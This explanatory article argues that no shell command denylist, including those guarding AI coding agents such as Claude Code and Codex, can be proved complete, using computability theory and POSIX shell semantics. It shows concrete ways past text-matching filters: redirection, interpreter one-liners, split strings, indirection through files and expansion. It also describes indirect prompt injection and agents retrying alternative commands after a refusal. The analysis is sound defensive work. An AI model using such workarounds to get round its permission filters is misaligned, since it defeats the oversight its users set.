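# Why no shell command denylist can be proved complete, and how to test and state what it covers

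## What is a shell command denylist, and what would make one complete?

A shell command denylist is a set of patterns that a program compares with each command before running it. The program refuses any command whose text matches a pattern and runs all others. Administrators use denylists to limit what people can do on a shared machine, and developers use them to limit AI coding agents, which write and run commands on a person's behalf. Denylists are appealing because the author lists only the few things that must not happen and leaves everything else alone. But a computer offers many ways to produce the same result, and the list stops only the ones whose text its author foresaw. Whether any list could stop them all becomes a precise question once we specify the result, the machine and the range of possible commands.

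### Commands and the programs that submit them

A shell is the program behind the text prompt in a terminal window. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), the chapter of the POSIX standard that defines the shell for Unix-like systems, calls it "a command language interpreter". The shell reads text, splits it into words and operators, works out which program the words name, and starts that program. The most common kind of command is the simple command, which *Simple Commands*, a page of GNU's Bash shell manual, defines as a sequence of words separated by blanks. The first word generally names the command to run, and the rest are its arguments. In `ls notes`, the program is `ls`, which lists files, and its argument is `notes`. An argument that begins with a hyphen, as in `ls -l`, usually switches on an option.

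The shell treats some punctuation as instructions. The character `>` sends a command's output to a file instead of the screen, which the standard calls redirection. The shell removes the `>` and the file name after it from the list of arguments, so the program never receives them. Other operators put several commands on one line. A semicolon runs them in turn, and `&&` runs the second only if the first succeeds.

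The standard also provides functions, such as `system()`, that let a program pass a line of text to the shell without anyone typing it. An administrator's maintenance tool can submit its commands this way. In a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, a language model writes the command and ordinary software around the model passes it on. That software can also include a filter, which is a program that applies a denylist or some other rule to a command's text before the command runs. An older Unix tool that works similarly is `sudo`, which runs a command with another user's rights, typically the administrator's, after checking the command against a file of rules.

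### Three lists, and what a rule looks like

Coding agents seldom rely on a denylist alone. Chen and Lin (2026) describe the common arrangement in *One Goal, Many Commands*, a study of 1,709 denylists from public code repositories. The denylist holds commands that the agent must never run, and the allowlist holds commands that it may run without asking. An evaluator decides whether to allow any command that matches neither list. The evaluator is usually the user, though some newer designs use a language model.

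When a command matches rules on more than one list, the strictest rule applies. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the rules that require asking the user, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Codex uses much the same precedence. In OpenAI's *Rules*, each rule carries the decision "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden", and when several rules match a command, Codex applies the strictest.

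A person may therefore still be asked to approve a command that the denylist misses. Chen and Lin doubt that this helps much. They cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93 per cent of requests, and conclude that the denylist provides most of the protection. The figure doesn't establish this, since a high approval rate could mean that people have stopped reading the requests or that most of the requests were harmless. In either case the person is a separate safeguard, and the commands they stop don't count as caught by the denylist.

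Rules are written in a few notations. A Codex rule is a prefix, a list of words that the command must begin with. The prefix `["touch"]` matches `touch mark`, where `touch` is the program, but not `echo touch`, where `touch` is only a word for `echo` to print. A position in the list can also hold alternatives. For example, a rule in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, which describes the company's own settings, matches commands that begin with either `gh pr view` or `gh pr list`.

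Claude Code's rules use the wildcard `*`, which stands for any text, including spaces. A small difference in a pattern can change which commands it matches. Anthropic explains that `ls *` matches `ls -la` but not the unrelated program `lsof`, while `ls*`, without the space, matches both.

A regular expression is a richer notation, with symbols for repetition, choice and positions in the text. In many dialects, `\b` marks the edge of a word, so `\btouch\b` finds the word "touch" anywhere in a line. Unlike the prefix, it also matches `echo touch`. The `sudo` rules file accepts regular expressions, but the manual that Arch Linux publishes warns against relying on them to exclude commands by the program's path.

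### Text and effect

All of these notations describe text, but a person who writes a rule against `touch` objects to something the command leaves behind on the machine. Chen and Lin make this distinction in their definitions. A deny rule is a function that takes a command with its arguments and returns true or false, and an operation is a mapping from one state of the machine to another. Which operations a command performs is determined only when it runs.

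OpenAI's checks for Codex rules test only the text of commands. A rule's author can attach sample commands that should match the rule and others that should not, and Codex compares them with the rule when it loads the file. This catches mistakes in writing the pattern, but it cannot catch a well-formed pattern that is wrong for its purpose, because Codex does not run the sample commands.

A small example shows the difference. The setting is an empty scratch directory on a machine with a POSIX shell and the standard utilities. The forbidden effect is that a file named `mark` exists in the directory after a command runs. The filter's only rule is to refuse any command whose text contains the word "touch". This rule is a natural first attempt because the `touch` utility is a familiar way to make an empty file. The utility is meant to set a file's access and modification times, but as OpenBSD's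 *touch* explains, it creates the file if none exists.

The filter correctly refuses `touch mark`. It also refuses `touch -c mark`, but the `-c` option tells `touch` not to create a missing file, so this command would have left the directory empty. The second refusal is a needless block, meaning that the filter stopped a command that would not have caused the forbidden effect.

The filter allows `> mark`, which names no program. Under the POSIX standard, the shell still performs the redirection, which creates the file `mark` if it does not exist. This command is a gap, meaning a command that causes the forbidden effect and that the filter allows.

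| Command | Leaves a file named `mark`? | Contains "touch"? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `touch mark` | yes | yes | rightly blocked |
| `touch -c mark` | no | yes | needless block |
| `> mark` | yes | no | gap |
| `ls` | no | no | rightly let through |

The filter has no bug, since it applied its rule correctly to each of these commands. The two bad outcomes occurred because the rule checks for a word in the command, not for what the command does to the file. Chen and Lin also set aside programming errors in the filter, reasoning that their case is stronger if a denylist fails even with flawless matching.

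### Complete and exact

Let *C* be the set of all commands anyone could submit. Let *E* be the subset of commands that cause the forbidden effect when run on the stated machine from the stated starting point, and let *D* be the subset the filter blocks. The gaps are the commands in *E* but not in *D*, written *E* \ *D*, and the needless blocks are the commands in *D* but not in *E*, written *D* \ *E*.

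A filter is complete when it has no gaps, meaning that it blocks every command that causes the effect (*E* ⊆ *D*). It is exact when it also has no needless blocks (*E* = *D*). The touch filter is neither, because `> mark` is a gap (in *E* \ *D*) and `touch -c mark` is a needless block (in *D* \ *E*).

Chen and Lin use a notion close to completeness. In their terms, a denylist fully blocks an operation on a given machine if it blocks every command there that performs the operation, and blocks at least one such command. They add the second condition to exclude operations that the denylist's author never meant to forbid. It matters only when *E* is empty, in which case a filter is trivially complete but Chen and Lin would not count the operation as blocked.

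The definition includes the machine and the starting point because *E* depends on both. If `mark` had already been in the directory, *E* would have included `ls`, which changes nothing, because the file would exist afterwards. On a machine without the `touch` utility, `touch mark` would produce an error message and no file, so it would not be in *E*. The filter's rule, and therefore *D*, would be the same in all these cases. Calling a denylist complete without naming an effect and a machine is therefore not a definite claim.

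A denylist blocks whatever any of its rules matches, so adding a rule can enlarge *D* but never shrink it. The new rule may close gaps or add needless blocks, but it cannot open a gap or remove a needless block. Suppose we add a rule against the character `>` to the touch filter. The rule closes the gap in the table, but it also blocks every command that uses `>` to save output to a file, whatever the file's name. It still does not block a program that copies another file to the name `mark`.

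If this process continues to its end, the filter blocks every command. Then *D* = *C*, and since *E* is a subset of *C*, the filter is complete but worthless, because nobody can do any work through it. Asking whether a filter is complete is therefore meaningful only when some useful commands must get through. If *U* is the set of those commands, *D* must contain all of *E* and nothing from *U*. No filter can meet this requirement if a command both does necessary work and causes the forbidden effect, since that command belongs to both *E* and *U*.

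Suppose that *U* and *E* have no command in common. If *U* is a short list known in advance, it is easy to build a complete filter that refuses everything outside *U*, which makes it an allowlist. People choose a denylist when they cannot or do not want to write *U* down, since an administrator or a coding agent may need thousands of different commands that nobody has listed. The filter must then use only the text of a command to separate the members of *E* from a large, open-ended collection of harmless commands, some of which look very similar. It may block some harmless commands by mistake. Those outside *U* are commands nobody has asked for, and the filter's author may gladly accept a few needless blocks inside *U*, but each of these must be weighed against the reason for choosing a denylist.

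### Accidents and adversaries

How much a gap matters depends on who submits the commands. In the example, the filter guards against slips by a user who always makes empty files with `touch`, because that user never encounters the gap. But a user who knows the rule and wants to create `mark` can simply run `> mark`.

The first use of a denylist is to prevent accidents by a cooperative user. Let *P* be the set of commands that this user is at all likely to submit. The filter is sufficient for this use if it blocks the commands in *P* that cause the effect, that is, if *E* ∩ *P* ⊆ *D*. This requirement is much weaker than completeness, and a short list can come close to meeting it because people and programs tend to repeat the same commands. Occasional failures may be tolerable if the harm is small. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code's deny rules in similar terms. It says that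 a rule covers the form of a command that the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". For enforcement that does not depend on the command's text, it refers readers to a sandbox, which restricts what a running program can reach.

The second use is to stop someone who searches for a gap. How often a command appears in ordinary work is then irrelevant, because the searcher is willing to submit commands that no one has typed before and needs only one gap. The filter therefore has to be complete over everything the searcher can submit.

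Administrators faced this problem well before coding agents existed. The `sudo` rules file lets an administrator permit all commands and then exclude some with an exclamation mark, which amounts to a denylist. CentOS's *sudo 1.8.6p3 ALL with negation manupdate.patch* adds a warning to the manual that permitting "all but a few" commands this way "rarely works as intended". In *Negation problems*, on the `sudo` mailing list, Chris told an administrator attempting this that such rules are "prone to clever abuse by knowledgable users". According to the manual that Arch Linux publishes, one reason is that a permitted program can run others once `sudo` has started it, and `sudo` doesn't check those against the rules unless the administrator has turned on further controls.

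For coding agents, Chen and Lin assume an adversary who has no direct access to the shell but can plant text that the agent will read. The text steers the language model into proposing the command the adversary wants, which is called indirect prompt injection. They also assume that the adversary knows the whole denylist. This is fairly realistic, since projects often keep the list in the same repository as their source code, where anyone who can read the code can read the rules.

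A coding agent can fall on both sides of this division. It may begin a session as a cooperative user and, after opening a planted file, submit commands chosen by an adversary, with the same denylist in force throughout. An agent can also search for gaps without ill will, by trying a different command for the same task after a refusal. A denylist written to catch mistakes then has to block deliberate workarounds, which is harder.

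## What does computability theory rule out?

To stop deliberate workarounds without stopping ordinary work, a filter would have to tell from a command's text whether the command causes the forbidden effect. Computability theory, which studies which questions an algorithm can answer, shows that no filter can do this for every command. This rules out an exact filter, but a filter that also blocks harmless commands can still be complete, so the case against denylists also needs an argument about the programs that a usable list lets through.

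### From halting to `mark`

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually halts or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose an algorithm H could. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text as input. G loops forever if H's output is "halts", and stops if H's output is "runs forever". When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about G, which contradicts the assumption that H is correct for every program.

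The proof uses no files or screen output, so it also covers programs that only calculate. Let P be such a program, with its input written into its text, and consider the command `P; > mark`, where `P` stands for the text that runs the program. The shell creates the file `mark` once P ends, even if P crashes. If P runs forever, the shell never gets to `> mark`. P itself never touches `mark`, so the command causes the forbidden effect if and only if P halts.

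Suppose we had an exact filter for this effect that always gave an answer. To learn whether P halts, we could pass the filter the text `P; > mark` without running P. The filter would refuse the text if P halts and approve it otherwise. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so every filter that always answers has at least one gap or one needless block. Pérez-Acle proves the same for an AI assistant whose programs must never perform one forbidden operation, using a construction he credits to Alfonseca and colleagues.

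The touch filter allows `P; > mark` for every P whose text lacks the word "touch", so it has a gap for each such P that halts. Adding a rule against `>` makes the filter refuse all of these commands, which is a needless block whenever P runs forever.

For some P, nobody knows which of the two errors the filter makes. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Let P check 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping only if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. Then `P; > mark` creates `mark` if and only if the conjecture is false. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> and no proof. Pérez-Acle ran a program of this kind for up to a million steps without seeing the forbidden operation, but that does not show whether a longer run would reach it.

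### Rice's theorem and other effects

The same argument rules out an exact filter for other effects, such as deleting a file or sending a message, if we replace `> mark` with a command that has that effect. Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the best-known general statement of this kind. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "touch", which a filter can easily check.

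Writers on security often apply Rice's theorem more widely than its proof allows. The theorem concerns the function from input to output that a program computes, and a program can change memory or files without changing its output. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) nevertheless illustrates the theorem with the property that a machine leaves part of its memory untouched. *Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash* (Caporaso and Corriero, 2007) proves related results with real programs and shell scripts, but its Bash proofs have the same limit because they treat two commands as equal if they print the same text, even if they create different files.

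Pérez-Acle fills this gap by proving a theorem about rules that judge programs only by their visible actions. If such a rule permits some programs and forbids others, no algorithm can sort all programs correctly by it. A program that runs forever and does nothing visible must be either permitted or forbidden. Any program that has done nothing visible so far might be this silent one, or might be about to do something that gives it the opposite classification. He uses this to construct a reduction like the one above.

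A language model used in place of the list of patterns has the same limit, because the software that runs the model is also an algorithm. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that an AI system which is accurate and trusted in judging whether programs enter predefined harmful states cannot also be a human-level reasoning system. A model's output is usually partly random, but this doesn't remove the limit. Pérez-Acle shows that if a randomised classifier were right with probability at least 2/3 on every program, we could convert it into a deterministic one that was always right.

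### Complete filters exist

The theorem shows that every filter makes an error somewhere, but the error may not matter. When P runs forever, `P; > mark` produces nothing, so nobody loses anything if a filter needlessly blocks it.

The theorem also doesn't prevent a filter from being complete. One that allows only `ls` on the example machine has no gaps. In a suitable language, banning a single word can be enough. Pérez-Acle enumerated every miniature program of a certain kind with three, four or five internal states, including more than five million with five states, and refused any that contained the forbidden operation. This rule had no gaps because his language has only one name for the operation and no other way to perform it. But it also refused harmless programs that contain the operation and never reach it. It allowed 71.9 per cent of the harmless programs with three states and only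 47.3 per cent of those with five.

Any complete filter that always answers must have infinitely many needless blocks. If it had only finitely many, listing those commands as exceptions would give an exact filter, which the reduction has ruled out. But the needlessly blocked commands may all lie outside *U*, the set of commands that someone needs. Whether a denylist can refuse all of *E*, the commands that cause the effect, without blocking any command in *U* depends on what *U* contains, and for programmers and coding agents it usually contains interpreters.

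### What an interpreter lets through

An interpreter, such as Python, is a program that runs the text of another program. Suppose the example machine also has Python, and the filter refuses any command containing "touch" or `>`. The command `python3 -c "open('mark', 'w')"` contains neither. The option `-c` tells Python to run the text that follows, which creates the file `mark` by opening it for writing.

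If a denylist allows a general-purpose interpreter to run on any input, and the interpreter can create files, then one of the permitted inputs is a program that creates `mark`, so the denylist has a gap whatever its other rules are. This argument doesn't rely on an undecidable problem. It also establishes that there is a gap, whereas the reduction establishes only that there is an error of one kind or the other.

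*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses the same idea against allowlists. It describes an agent that requests only two tools, both approved, one of which is an interpreter. The agent never requests a dangerous program by name, but it can pass one to the interpreter as data. Whether it does so on a given input depends on whether the other tool halts, so no algorithm can predict this for every input.

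A denylist can also check the interpreter's input, because that input is part of the command's text. Suppose we add a rule against the word "mark". Python can join strings, so `python3 -c "open('ma' + 'rk', 'w')"` creates the same file without containing the word. A rule against this spelling would miss other ways to split the name, and a program can also calculate the name from numbers.

Every program has infinitely many equivalents, because we can always add instructions that do nothing. Franco and Gershenson infer that no finite blacklist can block every program equivalent to a dangerous one. This is correct if each entry blocks only one program, but most denylists contain patterns. A single rule against "touch" blocks infinitely many programs, and the pattern `*` blocks every program. So we can't conclude that a list of patterns has gaps just because it is finite.

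For patterns, we need to assume that any program can be mechanically rewritten into a form that does the same thing in the interpreter but that none of the patterns match. Rewriting a program that creates `mark` then gives a gap. The assumption is plausible when the patterns match particular words, since a general-purpose language can assemble those words while the program runs. It is false when the patterns block the interpreter outright or allow it only with a few fixed inputs. Whoever writes such a denylist must restrict every other interpreter on the machine in the same way, including the shell, which has loops and variables.

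### One text in two host states

A simpler argument against exact filters uses neither infinity nor self-reference. A command's effect depends on its text and on the host state, which is everything else that affects the result, such as files, variables, installed programs and settings. Let *e*(*c*, *s*) be 1 if command *c*, run in host state *s*, leaves a file named `mark`, and 0 if it doesn't. A filter that reads only the text doesn't take *s* as an input, so it is a function *f*(*c*) that returns 1 to refuse the command and 0 to allow it.

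Suppose that for some command *c* there are two states with *e*(*c*, *s*<sub>1</sub>) = 1 and *e*(*c*, *s*<sub>2</sub>) = 0. Any filter *f* that depends only on the command's text gives the same answer in both states, so it cannot be exact in both. If *f*(*c*) = 0, it has a gap in *s*<sub>1</sub>, and if *f*(*c*) = 1, it has a needless block in *s*<sub>2</sub>.

Such commands are common. For example, `sh job` starts a shell that runs the commands in a file named `job`. The filter receives the same text whatever the file contains, but the command causes the forbidden effect if the file contains `> mark` and doesn't if it contains `ls`.

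A filter normally stays in place while one command after another changes the machine, so we usually can't avoid the problem by fixing the state, even though completeness and exactness refer to a stated machine and starting point. Let *S* be the set of states in which the filter must check commands, and let *E<sub>s</sub>* be the set of commands that cause the effect in state *s*. To be complete throughout, the filter must block the union of all the sets *E<sub>s</sub>*. To be exact throughout, it must block precisely *E<sub>s</sub>* in every state, which is possible only if these sets are all the same. If `job` contains `> mark` in even one state in *S*, then `sh job` is in the union, and a complete filter must block it even when the file is harmless.

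A user can also create the awkward state. One command writes `> mark` into `job`, and a later command runs `job`. An exact filter would have to allow the first command because it doesn't create `mark`.

If a filter read the contents of `job` before answering, its answer would depend on more than the command's text, so this argument wouldn't apply to it. The halting argument would still apply, because the file could contain `P; > mark`.

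### Confirming a gap and certifying that none remains

Anyone can demonstrate a gap by running a command that the filter allows and finding `mark` in the directory afterwards. In principle, a program could search for gaps systematically by listing all possible command texts in order of length and discarding those that the filter refuses. It would run each remaining command in its own copy of the starting state, a few steps per round, so that a command that never ends doesn't hold up the others. If the filter has a gap, this search will find it in finite time. Otherwise the search runs forever, and the lack of a result never proves that there is no gap.

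No procedure removes this asymmetry. Take any program P that only calculates, and let *F<sub>P</sub>* be the filter that refuses every text except `P; > mark`. This is a denylist, since one regular expression can match every string but one. *F<sub>P</sub>* has a gap if P halts and is complete if P runs forever. Suppose some procedure eventually certified every complete filter and never certified an incomplete one. We could then find out whether P halts by applying the procedure to *F<sub>P</sub>* while running P, and waiting until either P stopped or the certificate arrived. No method can decide this for every P, so no such procedure exists.

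Some filters can still be proved complete, such as the one that allows only `ls`. But no single method can certify every complete filter without also certifying some incomplete ones. Similarly, Franco and Gershenson say that a given agent may well be provably safe, but that any certification method that never passes an unsafe agent will fail to certify some safe one.

Whether a test can even confirm a failure depends on the effect chosen. A finite record of one run is enough to confirm that a file named `mark` was created. Pérez-Acle contrasts this with a confidentiality rule, under which a program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it received. If one copy of the program has published a line and the other hasn't, the second may just be slower, so an observer who ignores timing cannot always confirm a leak. He finds the same difficulty in requiring a program to eventually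 answer every request, because a missing answer may still arrive. Testing a filter against effects like these lacks even the one-sided certainty that `mark` provides.

### Cohen's contradictory virus

In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Fred Cohen (1984) reached a similar result about computer viruses, which are programs that infect others by inserting copies of themselves, possibly altered. He supposed that a detector could examine any program's text and always tell correctly whether it was a virus. He then described a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless. The detector is wrong either way, because the program infects nothing if it is classified as a virus and spreads if it isn't.

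The same technique finds an error in any given command filter. A command can run a copy of the filter on the command's own text and create `mark` if and only if the filter would allow it. Programs can readily obtain their own text, and Caporaso and Corriero show a one-line Bash script that prints itself. If the filter allows the command, it has a gap, because the command creates `mark`. If the filter refuses the command, the block is needless, because the command would not have created `mark`. A complete filter has no gaps, so it must make the second error. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four checkers that never approve an unsafe program. None of the checkers approved the program written for it, and none of the programs performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps. Each program was about 940 characters longer than its checker.

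Cohen also described what amounts to a denylist with one rule. His example virus begins with the line 1234567, and a modified run command refuses any program with that first line. An attacker who knows the rule can evade it by changing the line to 123456. Cohen then described a virus that inserts random statements between its necessary ones, so that its copies differ in text. He proved that no algorithm can always tell whether two such variants are equivalent.

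He concluded from these examples that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, and for any particular scheme there is a virus that evades it. The second claim is too broad, since no virus can evade a scheme that refuses every program. It does hold for the modified run command, which lets nearly everything run, and a typical denylist is much closer to that command than to a scheme that refuses everything.

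Cohen did not think that watching a program's behaviour would make exact detection possible. A compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, fits his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does this depends on its input, so a detector would have to judge the input, as it would with an interpreter. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) also considered defence against viruses infeasible in whole classes of systems.

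Later authors have mostly accepted the theorem and stopped requiring exact detection. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, compare detecting illegal access to resources to Cohen's problem, and propose a weaker form of risk assessment that an algorithm can carry out for a large class of programs. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends methods that work well in practice. Cohen had suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses in exchange for catching many. For a command filter, that means blocking some harmless commands and missing some harmful ones.

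### Finite machines and time limits

The halting problem concerns machines with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so whether `P; > mark` ever creates the file is decidable in principle. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> states. A deterministic program that runs for more than 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps must have returned to an earlier state, after which it repeats forever. A checker could therefore run `P; > mark` for that many steps and, if the file hadn't appeared, conclude that it never would.

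This takes too many steps to be useful in practice. One kilobyte of memory (8,192 bits) already allows about 10<sup>2466</sup> states. Pérez-Acle also proves that there is no general shortcut, because any checker that is right about every program using *m* bits needs on the order of 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps for some of them, and must itself use roughly *m* bits of memory or more. The calculation also assumes that the checker knows the starting state. A denylist receives only the command's text, so the host-state argument applies unchanged to a finite machine.

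If the machine stops every command after *T* steps, a checker can find out whether `mark` appears by running the command for *T* steps in a disposable copy of the machine. But a denylist is supposed to judge a command from its text, in far less time than the command might take to run. Cohen's construction applies here too. A command can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a verdict that arrives before the limit is wrong. Pérez-Acle concludes that a checker that is always right must sometimes take as long as the time limit, to within a constant factor.

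He tried this with eight checkers and limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, writing a separate program against each checker at each limit. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation, as a denylist does. The text search wrongly refused programs that contained the operation but, because they were refused, never performed it. The theorem therefore rules out a fast filter that is exact, but not one that is complete.

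A time limit also narrows what a favourable answer means. Franco and Gershenson point out that any dangerous program has a slow copy, which wastes time before doing the same thing. If the delay exceeds the limit, the slow copy does no harm on that machine, but it may do harm under a longer limit. A command can also save its progress in a file, so several commands, each within the limit, can together complete a longer calculation.

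Franco and Gershenson show that the safety of a whole agent session is decidable if a check can recognise each dangerous request and there are bounds on the number of entries the agent can keep in view, the size of each entry, and the running time of its tools. Removing any one of these bounds makes it undecidable. Even with all three, a tester who can only observe what the agent requests in chosen situations may need (*B* + 1)<sup>*L*</sup> + *L* − 1 observations, where *L* is the number of entries and *B* is the largest value an entry can take. For ten one-byte entries, that is about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

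These are worst cases, and programs that nobody designed to defeat a checker are much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 per cent performed the forbidden operation. Among the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, a test run of 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent and a run of 32 steps missed 0.2 per cent. Runs of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Random instructions are a poor model of what people and coding agents type, so the percentages don't carry over to shell commands. They suggest that short runs can catch most accidental violations, but someone looking for a gap can choose a program that delays its effect until after any fixed-length test ends.

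## Why does the text of a command not settle what it does?

Ordinary denylists usually fail for simpler reasons than undecidability. After a filter reads a command, the shell rewrites the text, chooses a program and starts it, and the program may then read its own files and settings. Each of these steps can change what the command does, even when the text the filter read is the same.

### Word expansion

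After splitting a line into words, the shell performs word expansion, which replaces certain notations inside the words with other text. The Open Group fixes the order of the stages:

1. Working from left to right, the shell replaces a leading `~` with the path of a home directory (tilde expansion), `$x` with the value of the variable `x` (parameter expansion), `$(...)` with the output of the command inside it (command substitution), and `$((...))` with the result of a calculation (arithmetic expansion).
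2. Field splitting divides the text that came from a `$` notation into separate words, normally at spaces, tabs and line breaks, unless the notation stood in double quotation marks.
3. Pathname expansion replaces a word that contains a wildcard, such as `*` or `?`, with the names of the files that match it.
4. Quote removal deletes the quotation marks and backslashes that the original text used for quoting.

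To follow one harmless command through these stages, suppose the scratch directory contains the files `m1` and `m2`, the user's home directory is `/home/ana`, and the variable `t` holds `echo touch`. The user submits `$t ~ $(echo mark) $((1+1)) m? "m?"`.

| After this stage | The words are |
|---|---|
| Splitting the line | `$t`, `~`, `$(echo mark)`, `$((1+1))`, `m?`, `"m?"` |
| Tilde, parameter, command and arithmetic | `echo touch`, `/home/ana`, `mark`, `2`, `m?`, `"m?"` |
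| Field splitting | `echo`, `touch`, `/home/ana`, `mark`, `2`, `m?`, `"m?"` |
| Pathname expansion | `echo`, `touch`, `/home/ana`, `mark`, `2`, `m1`, `m2`, `"m?"` |
| Quote removal | `echo`, `touch`, `/home/ana`, `mark`, `2`, `m1`, `m2`, `m?` |

The shell now takes the first word, `echo`, as the name of the command. `echo` receives the other seven words, prints them and creates no file.

If `t` holds `touch` instead, the same text runs `touch` with `mark` as an argument, which creates the file. The touch filter allows the command in both cases because the text doesn't contain the word "touch". The shell itself can't determine which program to run until it has expanded the words.

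The result also depends on the variable `IFS`, which lists the characters that field splitting treats as separators. If `IFS` held only a colon, the shell would not split `echo touch`. It would search for a program named `echo touch` and report an error. The standard requires a shell to reset `IFS` when it starts, but a later command in the same session can still change it.

People who read the standard closely can misjudge what expansion does. On the issue tracker of the Austin Group (2025), which maintains the standard, a reader asked whether the shell runs a command substitution when it expands a variable that holds the substitution's text. In practice it doesn't, since it treats the variable's value as plain text apart from field splitting and pathname expansion. A filter whose author assumed that it does would refuse harmless commands.

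A more careful filter could expand the command itself before matching its patterns, looking up the values of variables and the names of files. Command substitution is harder, because the only general way to learn what the inner command prints is to run it. In `echo "$(> mark)"`, the shell runs `> mark` to collect its output, which creates the file, and only then starts `echo` with an empty argument. A filter that fully expanded this text in the scratch directory would create `mark` before allowing or blocking the command. It could expand the text in a disposable copy of the machine, but it would then be testing the command by running part of it.

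### A formal model of the shell

Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, turned the standard's prose into a precise model called Smoosh, which also works as a shell. The model is a set of rules for single steps of the form

⟨σ, *c*⟩ → ⟨σ′, *c*′⟩

where *c* is the part of the command that remains to be done and σ is the current state. The state includes the shell's variables, functions, aliases, options and working directory, and the rules also consult the operating system. To find what a command does, we apply the rules until nothing remains of *c*. The state σ and the operating system together play the part of the host state *s* in the earlier argument.

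Running a command requires expanding its words, and expanding a word can require running another command, so the rules for the two refer to each other. For a command substitution, Smoosh opens a pipe, starts a second shell that runs the inner command and writes to the pipe, and reads all the output. It then removes any trailing line breaks, waits for the second shell to finish, and resumes the expansion. Smoosh requires 40 operating system operations: 24 for files, 14 for processes and signals, and 2 for the parser.

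Smoosh leaves out several things needed to judge `mark`. It uses the parser from dash, a small POSIX shell, so it doesn't model how text becomes a command. It also omits locale settings, which adapt a machine to a language and region.

Smoosh can run in a simulated mode that does not change the real machine. The simulation tracks which files and directories exist but not what the files contain, and it cannot run separate programs or redirect output to a file. It therefore cannot determine what `touch mark` or `> mark` would do. In its other mode, Smoosh produces the effect by running the command, as any shell does.

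The standard leaves some behaviour open. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant uses of "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined" in the edition they worked from. Smoosh implements one behaviour in each case, but a real shell may implement another. In one of their examples, the variable `usr` holds `root`, and `echo ~$usr` prints `~root` instead of the path of root's home directory, because the shell handles the tilde before it substitutes the variable. The 2024 edition of the standard doesn't specify the result of such a command.

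A different example can be adapted to create the file:

`f() { break; > mark; }; while true; do f; break; done`

This defines a function `f` and calls it inside a loop. `break` ends a loop, but here it appears in the function's body, outside the text of the loop. Most of the shells that Greenberg and Blatt examined ignore this `break` and go on to the next command, which in this example creates the file `mark`. In zsh and an older version of Bash, `break` ends the loop at once and the file never appears. To predict what the command will do, a filter would therefore need to take into account which shell will run it, and which version, as well as the command's text and the complete contents of the disk.

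Such disagreements are common. Smoosh failed none of 418 tests from the official POSIX suite, while Bash failed 4, dash 20 and mksh 35. The versions tested date from 2019 or earlier, and a failed test may have nothing to do with which files a command creates. Still, the results suggest that a proof about the POSIX standard would not automatically hold for the shell installed on a given machine.

### When parsing depends on running

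Before it can expand anything, the shell has to parse the text, which means working out its grammatical structure. For most commands the text is enough to do this. Andy Chu, who develops a shell called OSH, shows in Oils' *Parsing Bash is Undecidable* (2016) that Bash has an exception:

`array[X=b+2*3]=c`

In Bash, the effect of `array[X=b+2*3]=c` depends on whether `array` is indexed, with entries stored under numbers, or associative, with entries stored under text. Suppose `b` is 1. If `array` is indexed, Bash calculates 1 + 2 × 3, sets the variable `X` to the result, 7, and stores `c` under the number 7. If `array` is associative, Bash stores `c` under the literal text `X=b+2*3` and never sets `X`.

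Earlier code in the script can choose the kind of array at run time. In Chu's script the choice depends on whether the user supplied an argument, but any program could replace that test. No parser can always identify the right structure in advance, because it would have to predict the result of an arbitrary program, and the halting problem makes that impossible. The structure can also determine whether the script creates `mark`, for example if a later line creates the file only when `X` is 7.

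This exception is narrow. Chu describes it as the only construct in Bash that nobody can parse in advance, and most shells don't have associative arrays. He proposes requiring quotation marks around any text used as a key. A command filter could refuse unquoted text keys and block very few useful commands, so the exception matters little for denylists in practice.

Aliases are a more familiar case, and they show that Chu's "only" is too strong. An alias is a word that the shell replaces with other text before it parses the command. *Bash-Compliant PaSh* (Sabar, 2024) describes how aliases made it harder to extend PaSh to Bash scripts. PaSh is a tool that speeds up shell scripts by running parts of them in parallel. One of Sabar's scripts defines an alias whose text contains an opening quotation mark. A later line uses the alias and supplies the closing mark, so that line is valid only if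 the alias exists. When the definition is inside an `if`, a parser can't determine whether the alias exists without running the condition.

Bash avoids the problem by parsing and running a script piece by piece. The standard requires any shell that reads a program to execute each complete command before it splits the next one into words. But a filter that receives a script of several lines has to check all of them before the shell runs the first.

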